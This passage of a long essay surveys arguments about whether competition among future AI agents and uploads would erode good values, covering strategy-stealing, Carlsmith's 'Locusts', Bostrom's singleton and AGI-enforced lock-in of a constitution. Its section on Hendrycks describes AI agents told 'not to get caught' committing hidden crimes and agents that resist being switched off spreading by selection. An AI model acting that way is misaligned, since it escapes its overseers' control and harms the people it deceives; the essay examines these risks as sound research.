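Machines that could plan from distant goals and copy their values exactly would escape both problems. Selection would then act on how much they cared about the future, and Christiano concludes that it would favour patience. Patient investors reinvest more and end up richer. People who care about government a century from now will use their influence to shape it rather than to win victories today. Small differences in patience add up if they last. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes. The first investor's fortune grows at 5% a year, while the second's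 grows at 4% because he spends slightly more. After a century the first is 2.6 times as rich as the second, and after a thousand years he is about 14,000 times as rich.

Robin Hanson's *Long Views Are Coming* also argues that competition will eventually produce firms, nations or other units that plan far ahead, and that these will dominate. He calls this a "race to the top", because each unit gains by learning to plan and nobody has to coordinate. But progress has been slow. It took a lot of cultural selection before farmers saved grain for the winter and seed for the spring, and organisations today can manage modest plans of a few years but do badly with much longer ones. Hanson suspects that incentives are partly to blame, because a failed five-year plan can wreck a planner's career, while the failure of a fifty-year plan may not become apparent until that career is over.

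Hanson also suggests that if ordinary people can't be induced to take a long view, those who do may be organisations that people have released from close control and left to compete. These organisations might patiently pursue preferences that few people alive at the time shared. Hanson admits that this gives him pause, but fears that the alternative is a future nobody looks after.

### Copying the winner

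The strategy-stealing assumption is the most general form of the argument. Its name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) starts with a world in which AI systems with their own goals control 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each controlling as much as the AI systems. If every group gathered influence as effectively as the AI systems did, by symmetry each would end up with as much as they did, so humanity could expect to keep 99%. The groups need to gather "flexible influence", meaning resources and power that they can later use for whatever they decide they want.

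Selection can't tell apart agents that behave alike. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory to criticise Christiano, but it also shows why his argument works when it does:

rate of change of a group's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

In the equation, a group's values can change its share only by changing its growth rate, so groups that grow equally fast keep the shares they started with.

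This protects bad values just as well as good ones. If kind agents hold 1% of the world's resources when the race begins, they can expect to hold about 1% when it ends, and cruel agents keep their share too. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how resources are divided at the start.

*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, sorts the exceptions he lists into groups. Some goals make it easier to gather influence. People can more easily build an AI or an institution to pursue something they can check, and profit is much easier to check than human flourishing. Simple goals are also easier to coordinate around. Some values depend on living humans to work out what the resources are eventually for, so anyone who holds these values has to keep those humans alive throughout the race. Values that are easy to argue for also help, as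 long as humans matter strategically.

Threats are a separate problem. In the symmetry argument, Taylor assumes that the parties are dividing a fixed total, but an agent that can destroy things others value may be able to extort more than its share. Making the same threat in return doesn't help if the first agent has nothing comparable to lose.

Christiano also argued about the assumption with the computer engineer Wei Dai. As a first approximation, Christiano counted only the part of each party's preferences that concerns the long term. People who care mostly about the present would then have less influence over the distant future, but he thought this would give AI systems only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He has a point. If humans control 99% of resources but commit only a hundredth of that to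 the long term, while the AI commits all of its 1%, the two sides start with almost equal resources for the long term. Christiano answered that he too was worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future.

Dai's other objection was that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI assistant that respected its user's mistakes would do worse than a rival that made none. Christiano replied that users wouldn't need to understand the strategy, since they could ask their AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described such assistants handling much simpler requests, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano said those descriptions applied to a stage of training, and that the AI people actually used would learn from an even smarter one. Strategy stealing therefore depends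 on having a capable AI that does what its owner wants. Dai suggests treating the strategy-stealing assumption as a goal, which seems right for anyone who doesn't yet have such an AI.

### Patient egoists and patient fanatics

Even if patient agents win the competition, they may not be altruists. Tomasik accepts that altruists who plan ahead may survive, but he doubts that they will displace everyone else. Corporations and rich people already strongly influence governments, and he can't see how caring about the world a million years from now would help anyone dislodge them. Altruists might do it by influencing advanced AI, but rich egoists will invest in AI companies too. And an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist.

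The doubt about long horizons is strongest over the next century or so. An investor who is 2.6 times as rich as his rival after a hundred years could lose the whole advantage to one well-timed political deal. A 14,000-fold advantage would be much harder to overturn, unless the shrewd short-term planners had already made their position permanent. In any case, altruists can keep their values without displacing anyone, as long as they keep up with their rivals.

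The objection about long-lived egoists is harder to answer. Christiano expects preferences about what happens to oneself to disappear eventually, but he limits the claim to "a narrow conception of personal identity". Someone who thinks he will still be around in a billion years can qualify as patient without changing his preferences.

Christiano's hope also depends on what people want for the distant future. He thinks people are more generous and fair-minded when they think about the distant future than about next year. Judged by his own values, he guesses, a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by those values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He concedes that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

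Crawford thinks this leaves out fanatics, who also care intensely about the future. In one of his simulations, patient altruists start as 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, and fanatics start as 0.2% with a growth rate of 1.8. Everyone else cares only about the short term and has a growth rate of 1. The altruists peak at just over 20% of the population, by which time the fanatics already make up about half. After 20 units of time, the altruists are back to about 1% and the fanatics make up nearly all the rest.

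Crawford chose these growth rates for illustration, and he admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. He thinks it equally implausible that altruists would always grow faster than every kind of fanatic. The simulation doesn't settle whether fanatics would outgrow altruists, because it assumes a difference in growth rates, while the strategy-stealing assumption implies that the altruists would copy whatever made the fanatics grow. They could copy the fanatics' close-knit groups and simple slogans. They would presumably refuse to copy terror, which would put them at a disadvantage if terror worked.

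Crawford also argues that careful people may hesitate when others act. Someone who cares about the whole future sees more at stake in a drastic step, and is more aware that it might turn out badly or that his values might be mistaken. Without these worries, a person with short-term aims can reshape an institution for his own benefit. If acting before thinking is the fastest route to lasting influence, patience could be a disadvantage.

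Shulman's plan contains a partial answer, because the probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders, sent out behind the frontier, instead of a finished description of a good future. The Eudaimonians could then launch at once and spend the next billion years deciding what they wanted. But the probes would have to recognise genuine orders, and the Eudaimonians would have to make sure that the right people could still send them.

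### Keeping a plan for ten billion years

Hanson commented on Shulman's argument when it appeared. He agreed that patient colonists who controlled a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of whatever was left unburned. But they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, then stop once their settlements had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect it, which he thought required "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply in the same discussion was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. A young man who plans to make a fortune and give it away at sixty may have changed by then, but a probe can still have its original instructions if it copies them accurately.

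Accurate copying matters even for goals that don't put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi describes Hanson's gloomier scenario, in which agents that want to use resources for anything besides reproducing themselves gradually lose out to agents that don't. Goals other than reproduction might disappear, just as whales' feet did. In biology, an unused organ can decay even if keeping it is no disadvantage, because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. A goal that an agent won't act on for billions of years could decay in the same way, through copying errors that selection doesn't remove.

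Digital storage makes those errors much easier to repair. Suppose a probe stores three copies of its instructions, compares them at regular intervals, and goes by the majority where they differ. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place between checks, a mistake gets through only when two copies fail at the same place, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, three would have to fail together, and the chance falls to about one in a hundred quadrillion. Five copies would take up only about five billionths of the probe's storage.

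This answers much, but not all, of Carlsmith's worry about how much agents must give up to prevent value drift. Error correction keeps the wording of an agent's values the same, but an agent that learns may come to understand that wording differently. Carlsmith also doesn't want a future where nothing ever changes, since good values may themselves require reflection and growth. Allowing the right changes while blocking the wrong ones is much harder than comparing copies. Values may also change while agents are competing, before anyone can store them reliably.

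### Handicaps that an agent cannot copy away

Some of the other disadvantages on Carlsmith's list would take a fixed amount of an agent's resources once, while others would take some at every step. An agent that loses 1% of its resources once and then grows as fast as everyone else stays about 1% behind, whereas a 1% handicap in every generation would eventually eliminate it.

The resources needed to protect vulnerable dependants could stay roughly constant as an agent grows. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour an agent uses from the values that direct it and from the things the agent values. Someone who hires a security guard to protect his children doesn't need the children to be good at fighting. In the same way, human values could compete even if human workers couldn't, provided capable AI systems worked on humanity's behalf. If keeping humans safe takes one unit of resources, that is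 1% of a budget of 100 units but only 0.01% of a budget of 10,000. The danger is greatest early on, when humans and their home planet are most of what there is to protect and a rival can threaten all of it at once.

Moral constraints are more likely to put an agent at a disadvantage repeatedly, because an agent that won't lie may lose every contest that a lie would win. Carlsmith acknowledged under questioning that his argument is slightly unfair here, since he gets to choose the rival. A real competitor might be held back by scruples of its own. Honesty can also help, since an agent that visibly can't cheat may get deals from partners like FairBot that an unscrupulous agent can't, though nobody has shown that these gains would outweigh the losses.

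The winning strategy might itself do harm. One worry in the discussion of Shulman's argument was that the probes might be able to suffer. The reply was that they would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so any suffering would be small next to the happiness that followed. This may satisfy someone who weighs total good against total harm, but anyone who thinks it wrong to cause the suffering at all will reject it and might have to stay out of the race.

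The same problem could arise in politics. Carlsmith points out that the reassuring record of free societies in competition covers about a hundred years and a small range of political arrangements, and that a much less pleasant arrangement might compete better. To copy that arrangement, an agent that valued freedom would have to give up the freedom it was competing to protect, at least for a time.

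### Why the Locusts will not sign

Locust values are the hardest case because the patient agents can't end the race by bargaining. Suppose two rivals have 50 units of resources each, and each burns 40 to keep up with the other, leaving 10 for whatever it wants. If both stopped, each would have all 50 to use as it liked. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both gain from that agreement. A Locust wouldn't, because it wants to burn its resources on growth. Its rival can't win its agreement with an offer either, since the only thing a Locust would accept is more resources to burn on growth.

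A Locust might still accept a border if fighting over one would slow it down. But it would burn everything on its own side and keep the agreement only while that suited it. Carlsmith compares being nice to such an agent to cooperating with a program that always defects.

One Locust can also spoil an agreement among everyone else. Ten patient civilisations might all prefer to expand slowly and save their resources. If a Locust is expanding next to them, they have to match its pace or lose territory, so they burn resources they could otherwise have agreed to save. They may keep their values but lose much of what they hoped to use to pursue them. How much they lose depends on how much faster they can expand by burning more resources, and on whether they can defend the territory they have settled using few resources.

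The alternative is to make sure there are no Locusts. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested that everyone else could agree to tolerate any values except those. Carlsmith thought this would help if only a narrow range of values turned out to be dangerous. Such a pact is at least possible, because everyone who signs it stands to lose from the Locusts. It might even seem easy to keep, since one reply in the discussion of Shulman's argument was that launching the first probes would take an enormous collective effort, and few people would rally around pure replication.

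But Locusts might appear without anyone trying to build them. Carlsmith thinks agents gain a slight advantage whenever they begin to value power or growth a little more for its own sake, so competition could produce Locusts by small steps. To prevent this, someone would have to notice the steps and be strong enough to stop them wherever they occurred.

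## The case that only a single authority can stop the race

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that if the future were heading somewhere terrible, only a single authority, which he calls a singleton, could police competition widely enough to change course. He doesn't predict that competition will destroy what people value, but he thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that it won't.

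### Wealth with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom's first scenario concerns mind uploads, which are software copies of working human brains. Engineers gradually learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules that other uploads can hire. An upload that does its accounts once a month can then rent a specialist's arithmetic skills instead of keeping its own. It can do the same with language, and eventually with decisions about its own life. Some uploads would rather do things for themselves, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. The economy might end up richer and more intelligent than ever but contain no conscious beings.

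In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People like jokes, music, love and sport partly because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The most competitive worker of the future might do only dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Neither outcome is certain. Bostrom concedes that modules may work well only with others designed to fit them, in which case whole minds could remain the most efficient unit. Carlsmith raises the possibility that any agent able to model itself and the world is conscious, so that competition couldn't remove consciousness without removing intelligence. Play might also survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much, because uploads don't need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect an upload and certify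 its abilities using far fewer resources. Some displays aren't worth preserving anyway. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

Copying would make the pressure much stronger than it is for people today. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, but uploads could double their numbers in days. A population that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. A government that guaranteed every upload an income and let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt.

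### Bans, taxes and markets

Bostrom thinks the least promising way to protect the hobbyists is to prevent their rivals from arising. Careful copying can eliminate random errors, but uploads would also change by combining modules, adding abilities, learning and picking up ideas from one another. Blocking these changes would mean banning experimentation, and he thinks such a static world would be bad in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical or ethical way to remove them from the population.

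Bostrom suggests a partial remedy for uploads that want to keep their values. Before changing itself, an upload could make a copy and authorize it to undo the change if the original would have rejected the result. But this does not restrain uploads that would rather win the competition than keep their values. He therefore treats prevention as a supplement, useful against specific dangers such as powerful AI systems hostile to human values.

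Bostrom thinks changing the payoffs is more promising. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine who prospers, so he rejects the complaint that protecting hobbyists would mean propping up the unfit. He prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind worth having to banning outsourcing, because a ban would lose the work that outsourcing does best. Under a tax, firms would still outsource where they gain most from it.

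The hobbyists don't have to win everywhere. Suppose they own half of the world's 100 units of resources, and then unconscious robots that can own property raise the total to 1,000 but cut the hobbyists' share to a tenth. The hobbyists would then have 100 units instead of 50.

Bostrom doubts that people who value such lives could preserve them in a free market just by paying for them, without taxes. The more efficient agents might seize the hobbyists' property in a coup or lobby for laws that gradually transfer it, and they would probably reach unclaimed resources first. Even if their property were secure, some hobbyists or their descendants might lose interest in the old way of life, and their population would shrink unless as many others took it up.

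There is also a free-rider problem. Suppose a million people would like hobbyists to exist in the distant future, and every pound in a conservation fund is worth a hundredth of a penny to each of them. If all of them give £100, each gets a benefit he values at £10,000. But if someone decides alone, giving £100 is worth only a penny to him, so he keeps the money. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the fund stays empty.

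### A levy and a way to escape it

Under the growth rule, a tax would have to cancel the difference in growth rates to hold shares of wealth constant. Suppose the outsourcers' wealth grows continuously at 5% a year and the hobbyists' at 3%. If they start equal, the outsourcers are e^(0.02 × 100), or about 7.4, times as rich as the hobbyists after a century. An annual tax of 2% on the outsourcers' wealth would reduce their growth to 3% and keep the shares equal.

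The levy can be smaller if the hobbyists receive the money. If each side owns half of everything, a 1% levy funds a 1% subsidy, and both sides grow at 4%. If the hobbyists own only a tenth, a 0.2% levy funds a 1.8% subsidy and both sides grow at 4.8%, so protecting a small minority could be cheap.

But the levy has to apply everywhere. Suppose one country has 1% of the world's wealth and its outsourcers pay no levy, while wealth everywhere else grows at 3% a year. That country will hold half the world's wealth in about 230 years, or about 345 years if it starts with 0.1%. Firms could shorten both periods by moving there to escape the levy.

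Governments that foresaw this might abolish their own levies at once. Without coordination, foresight could therefore make things worse because, as Bostrom notes, it could soon bring about what selection would otherwise take a long time to produce.

A local power can control selection among its own inhabitants, but selection then acts on the local powers instead. Those that use resources to support hobbyists fall behind those that don't. A singleton could support hobbyists without falling behind because it would have no external competitors.

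This argument holds as long as the difference in growth lasts and the faster powers can turn growth into a larger share of the world. If every country had a fixed, secure territory, the untaxed country would eventually stop growing at its borders, and its neighbours could keep subsidising whomever they liked. Bostrom replies that agents who keep what they have while others expand still lose the chance to put the remaining resources to better use. That reply applies only while there are unclaimed resources. The claim that only a singleton can stop the race is therefore too strong if defence takes few resources and all the territory is already taken.

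### An alliance that nobody can leave

Bostrom also considers a fight over resources. He expects each faction to include both efficient agents and hobbyists, and to bargain for the support of anyone still uncommitted. Unlike human allies, who can change sides, advanced agents might commit themselves permanently, perhaps by letting their allies scan their minds and control their motives. Some hobbyists would get good terms from the eventual winners, who could never go back on the deal.

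The survivors might enjoy permanent peace, but they would first have to pay for weapons and protection and risk a war that killed everyone. Bostrom argues that the parties would do better to form a singleton without fighting, since the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term broadly. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could qualify. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

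Even a moral code could be a singleton. Agents might adopt a code of favouring anyone else who follows it. Suppose following the code lowers an agent's growth by two percentage points a year, while favours from other followers raise it by four points if everyone else follows the code, and by proportionately less if fewer do. An agent then grows faster by following the code once more than half of the others do. Above that level, the rest join out of self-interest, and below it the code dies out. Followers would have to identify one another, and might have to penalise members who traded secretly with outsiders. Otherwise the code could weaken, as Dawkins's retaliators do when plain doves become common.

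Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that his view overlaps with the hope that capable agents will agree not to race. A self-enforcing pact that covered every possible competitor could be a singleton without a ruler. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything less than full coverage would work, and whether a pact among equals could achieve full coverage.

### How bodies and beehives hold together

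A singleton with no outside rivals could still lose control of its own members. Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals, whose cells descend from ancestors that lived and reproduced independently. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes two common arrangements that limit competition among cells.

The first is that many animals develop from a single cell. All their cells are then genetically identical, apart from new mutations, so a cell that gives up its own reproduction still helps to pass on its genes. Starting from one cell also puts selfish mutants at a disadvantage. If a selfish mutation gets into an egg, the egg develops into a body made entirely of selfish cells, which does badly against other bodies.

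The second is that early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will produce eggs and sperm. A liver cell that later multiplies out of control has no descendants in the next generation.

Being nearly identical isn't enough to prevent competition. Some amoebae gather into a group and build a sterile stalk that holds up reproductive spores. Members of a group have an average relatedness of 0.98, where 1 means perfect clones, yet some still cheat by becoming spores more often than their share. A singleton made of copies of one AI would start out like a body grown from a single cell, but copies that learned different things might not keep the same interests.

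Bodies therefore also police their cells. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe overlapping checks on cell division, and mechanisms that make a cell kill itself or stop dividing when it starts multiplying improperly. Cancer develops when such controls fail. Besides multiplying, cancer cells may survive when they should die, stop performing their normal functions, divert the blood supply and destroy the tissue around them.

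Cancer occurs in almost all kinds of vertebrates, but rates vary. In more than 9,000 post-mortems, examiners found it in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds. More than 380 post-mortems of naked mole rats found no malignant tumours. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, larger groups have more trouble detecting and suppressing cheats, yet Aktipis and colleagues report that whales and elephants get less cancer than their number of cells would suggest. A growing group can therefore still suppress cheats if its methods of policing them also improve.

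Honeybee workers police one another. A worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers remove about 99% of them. According to *Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load*, at most one worker in a thousand cheats. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* suggests two reasons for this policing. Workers may be more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and egg-laying by workers may make the colony less efficient.

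In insect colonies, policing seems to do more than family ties to keep workers from laying eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared honeybees with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. Susan Milius reported in *Science News* that workers with closer family ties were more likely to lay. Ten species is a small sample, but the result suggests that AI agents with a common origin would still need enforcement.

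Newcomers can get past police who keep order among their own members. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can produce daughters without mating. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, describe how the descendants of a single such worker have invaded colonies of a neighbouring subspecies since 1990. The invaders lay eggs, and the host queen disappears. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, they also do not forage, so the colony dwindles and dies. Such invasions destroy thousands of colonies a year.

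The hosts can improve their defences. Neumann and Pirk put 50 young workers from the invading line into each of four colonies, and later repeated the test with new bees. The invaders' average daily losses rose from 19.7% in the first round to 39.4% in the second. Harmless workers of the hosts' own subspecies, from an unrelated queen, also went missing in the second round, at an average of 21.3% a day. The guards presumably threw some of them out by mistake. An authority that tries to catch dangerous newcomers early may make the same kind of error.

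The comparison with bodies suggests that policing can work well, but it also points to a danger. Bodies have good defences because those with worse ones left fewer descendants. A singleton has no rivals, so selection among singletons can't improve its defences, and it would have to rely on foresight instead. Howe and colleagues point out that most cancers die with their host and never have time to evolve complex adaptations. The exceptions are cancers that spread between animals, as some do among dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams. The one in dogs has evolved to evade its hosts' defences. If a singleton lasted for millions of years, a selfish faction inside it might have just as long to adapt.

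### A constitution enforced by machines

AI might provide a substitute for the fresh start that an animal gets from a single cell. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarises an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*.

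Suppose a country or coalition dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It then puts the AGI in charge, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that won't. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places in case of accidents. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that their goals have stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

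Ordinary error correction can only preserve the constitution's wording, but the original AGI could also judge how to apply that wording to a new case. But it might not understand what a much more capable successor was doing, or might misjudge a situation unlike any in its training. The scheme also assumes that the original AGI's makers gave it the right goals. If they made a mistake, every check against the original would preserve the mistake.

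Rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty without either ruling the other. Each would have to verify that all of the other's police and military AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this should be possible in principle once people understand neural networks well enough. Sabotage would be a danger, as with treaty bots.

A government might not need permanent control at the start. The Forethought essay gives the example of leaders who are secure for 10 years and use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40. Whether they could continue indefinitely depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. If it stayed at 10%, they would have a 35% chance of keeping power for ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If it halved each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of keeping power forever.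 Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever" isn't at issue, because a power that dominated Earth would still face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

### What control could cost

The mechanisms that protect a good constitution would protect a bad one equally well. Today, if one country adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to copy. Bostrom points out that these checks would not operate in a bad singleton. MacAskill fears that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths. A dictator who could design the population's preferences might not need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

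Carlsmith wants some restraint on competition but finds the means of imposing it frightening. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority that waited until a dangerous kind of agent was powerful might be too late to stop it, so it would have to act while that agent was weak and perhaps had done nothing wrong. It might also suppress new kinds of agent that would have turned out better than their makers.

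Early suppression may not always be necessary. In the tax example, outsourcers who start with a millionth of the world's wealth, and whose wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, take about 460 years to reach a 1% share. An authority that kept good records could watch them for a long time before acting. This supports Bostrom's claim that a singleton could allow experiments and intervene later if they went wrong. But agents that doubled their numbers in days would leave the authority very little time to act.

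Carlsmith's other main fear is stagnation. A world without competition might be badly run, and its rulers might suppress anyone who tried to do better, as guilds and monopolies have done. Hanson also worries that cultures drift into harmful habits when competition between them weakens. MacAskill adds that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't simply inherit their parents' views. If people can design their successors, they may lock in the moral opinions of their own time.

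Defenders of a singleton reply that it could intervene much less than people imagine. Bostrom describes one that guarantees security and otherwise leaves its inhabitants alone, so that they hardly notice it. It could also deliberately maintain a variety of societies, so that a failing society could learn from the others. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) favors "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and many possible futures remain open. He opposes committing now to any particular vision of the future.

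These descriptions show that a singleton needn't be oppressive, but they don't show how to get a good one. As Carlsmith warns, people who ask for more central control usually imagine their favourite version and may get another. Even a tolerant authority would have to be strong enough to stop any group from outgrowing the rest, so it could also abolish the societies it had promised to leave alone. Dividing the power to enforce the rules might help if no branch could act without the others, but the branches would then need a reason not to combine.

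Bostrom's best reply is that refusing to create a singleton may not prevent one. A state or small group with a decisive lead in AI could take control by itself, and he argues that an authority created beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. He thinks it is more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. MacAskill also expects rapid progress in AI would leave one country or coalition far more powerful than the rest.

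Even so, Bostrom treats what to promote now as a separate question, partly because trying to create a singleton by force could start the war it was meant to prevent. A temporary authority that people planned to try and then dissolve might not be safer. If its leaders can use 10 years of security to gain another 20, they could use an emergency mandate to prevent anyone from dissolving it.

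## The case that defectors and newcomers bring selection back

Restraint on competition may eliminate the people or agents who practise it. The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, made this argument about birth control in 1960. If most people chose to have small families, those with the strongest desire for children would have more children than others, and many of those children would inherit the desire. He thought that *Homo progenitivus*, his name for people with an urge to have children, would eventually replace *Homo contracipiens*, the people who used contraception, though this might take hundreds of generations.

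The ecologist Garrett Hardin extended the argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay about resources that everyone may use and nobody has a reason to protect. Some people will respond to an appeal for smaller families, and others will ignore it. Suppose half the couples in a population raise two children, the other half raise three, and children marry within their own group and copy their parents' family size. Descendants of the larger families make up 60% of the next generation, 88% after five generations and 98% after ten. This doesn't require a gene for large families, because a habit that parents teach their children spreads the same way. Hardin concluded that any appeal to conscience, whether about births, grazing or pollution, gradually breeds conscience out of the population.

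His remedy was coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to, such as taxes and penalties. If every couple in the example had to stop at two children, the takeover would end. The argument is therefore much stronger against voluntary restraint, where each AI agent decides to make fewer copies of itself, than against limits that agents enforce on one another.

Hardin assumed that the state would have to enforce restraint. Assadi answers with the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that enforced it themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of fishing licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, and each fisher moved one spot along each day, so nobody could keep the best water. The fishers watched for cheats themselves. The limit on licences also kept newcomers from crowding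 in, which a promise among the existing fishers to catch less would not have done.

### Hendrycks's argument about AI agents

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. AI agents will differ because companies will adapt them to different jobs, new agents will resemble old ones, and some kinds will spread faster than others. He expects the kinds that spread fastest to be selfish, in the sense that they spread more at the expense of others, whatever their intentions.

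In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the looser instruction can do everything the other can, and can also commit profitable crimes that nobody will discover. Similarly, agents that are harder to switch off will tend to last longer. Companies that refuse to use such agents lose business to companies that do.

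Hendrycks also argues that selection doesn't require reproduction, as long as later versions resemble earlier ones. In his example, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product. Similarly, if every agent imitates the tactics of whichever agent is winning, ruthless tactics can take over while the number of agents stays the same. An agreement that limits copying would therefore also have to cover how agents behave.

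He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent competitive struggles and so thwart selection. He also thinks AIs might well cooperate with one another, since they could return favours, build reputations and recognise their own kind. But he worries that they would leave humans out because we would have little to offer them, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

Hendrycks even argues that unchecked selection would be bad for AIs, because it could trap them in arms races that waste resources and cause suffering. One remedy he considers more promising is for cooperators to band together against exploiters. He thinks universal altruism is unstable if nobody defends it, for the same reason that Dawkins's all-dove population is.

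He offers the harm to AIs as a reason for people to intervene, but AIs as capable as he expects could see that reason for themselves. He gives a good account of what unrestrained competition would produce, but a much weaker one of whether the competitors would restrain it.

### Hanson's dream time and cultural drift

Hanson doubts that the present "dream time" of wealth and weak selection can last, because growth at recent rates can't continue for long on a historical scale. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would be about 10⁸⁶ times larger, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Once growth stops, populations can catch up with the economy.

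In more recent essays, Hanson argues that freedom from selection also damages the values it was supposed to protect. The world once had many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink, lose wars or copy their neighbours. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few large, similar cultures, and wealth and peace protect these from the results of their mistakes. Their values now change faster than before, and because there are few alternatives and little selection against bad changes, Hanson expects most changes to be harmful. He considers low birth rates the main symptom and expects fertile, insular groups such as the Amish and Haredi Jews to eventually replace the people around them.

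This kind of failure could happen even if every member of a pact kept the rules, because the values the pact was meant to protect could drift until they no longer supported it. But the replacement Hanson predicts requires outsiders. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who imagines a totalitarian world state that stagnates without falling behind, because it has no rivals. Stagnation might even help it survive, since its rulers could follow the simple rule of avoiding all change. A pact that covered everyone might likewise decay for a very long time without collapsing.

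Hanson would rather let competition continue. He accepts that his descendants will go on competing, partly by cooperating, and that their values will change as the world does. He thinks large systems tend to decay, and that competition between the largest units has been the only robust remedy. He expects our descendants eventually to value reproduction directly, after which selection would no longer favor a change in their values.

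He thinks this is tolerable because billions of years of competition have, on average, produced animal and human lives worth living. He gives the mild example of descendants who communicate by text and lose interest in music but still enjoy other arts. Descendants who valued only reproduction might lose interest in all the arts, and in much else. The history of competition is also less reassuring than it looks, because those animals and humans had pleasures that helped them reproduce, whereas Bostrom worries that future workers might compete better without any pleasures.

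### One cheat against a coalition

Selection could return through members who cheat in secret, agents created after the agreement, competition between rival pacts, or drift. These need different defences, though one reply is relevant to several of them: a rare defector would face a coalition that holds nearly all the world's resources.

In Dawkins's game a lone hawk meets the doves one at a time, and they never combine against it, but AI agents could. If a cheat controls a millionth of all resources and the coalition devotes a thousandth of its own to enforcement, the enforcement budget is about a thousand times everything the cheat has. A cheat with a small advantage would also need hundreds of generations to grow from that share to even 1% of the total, so the coalition would have plenty of chances to act.

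This is a strong reply, but it assumes that resources determine who wins. Assadi points out that a group with 5% of the world's output could have considerable leverage over the other 95% if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul. A cheat that could destroy what the others valued might not need to outgrow them to gain leverage over them.

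The coalition also has to detect agents that cheat. Suppose cheating makes an agent's lineage grow 1% faster each generation, and inspectors catch and remove 5% of cheats each generation. Relative to the honest population, every 100 cheats are replaced by about 96 in the next generation, so cheating dies out. In general, cheating dies out if the percentage of cheats removed each generation is larger than roughly the percentage growth advantage that cheating brings.

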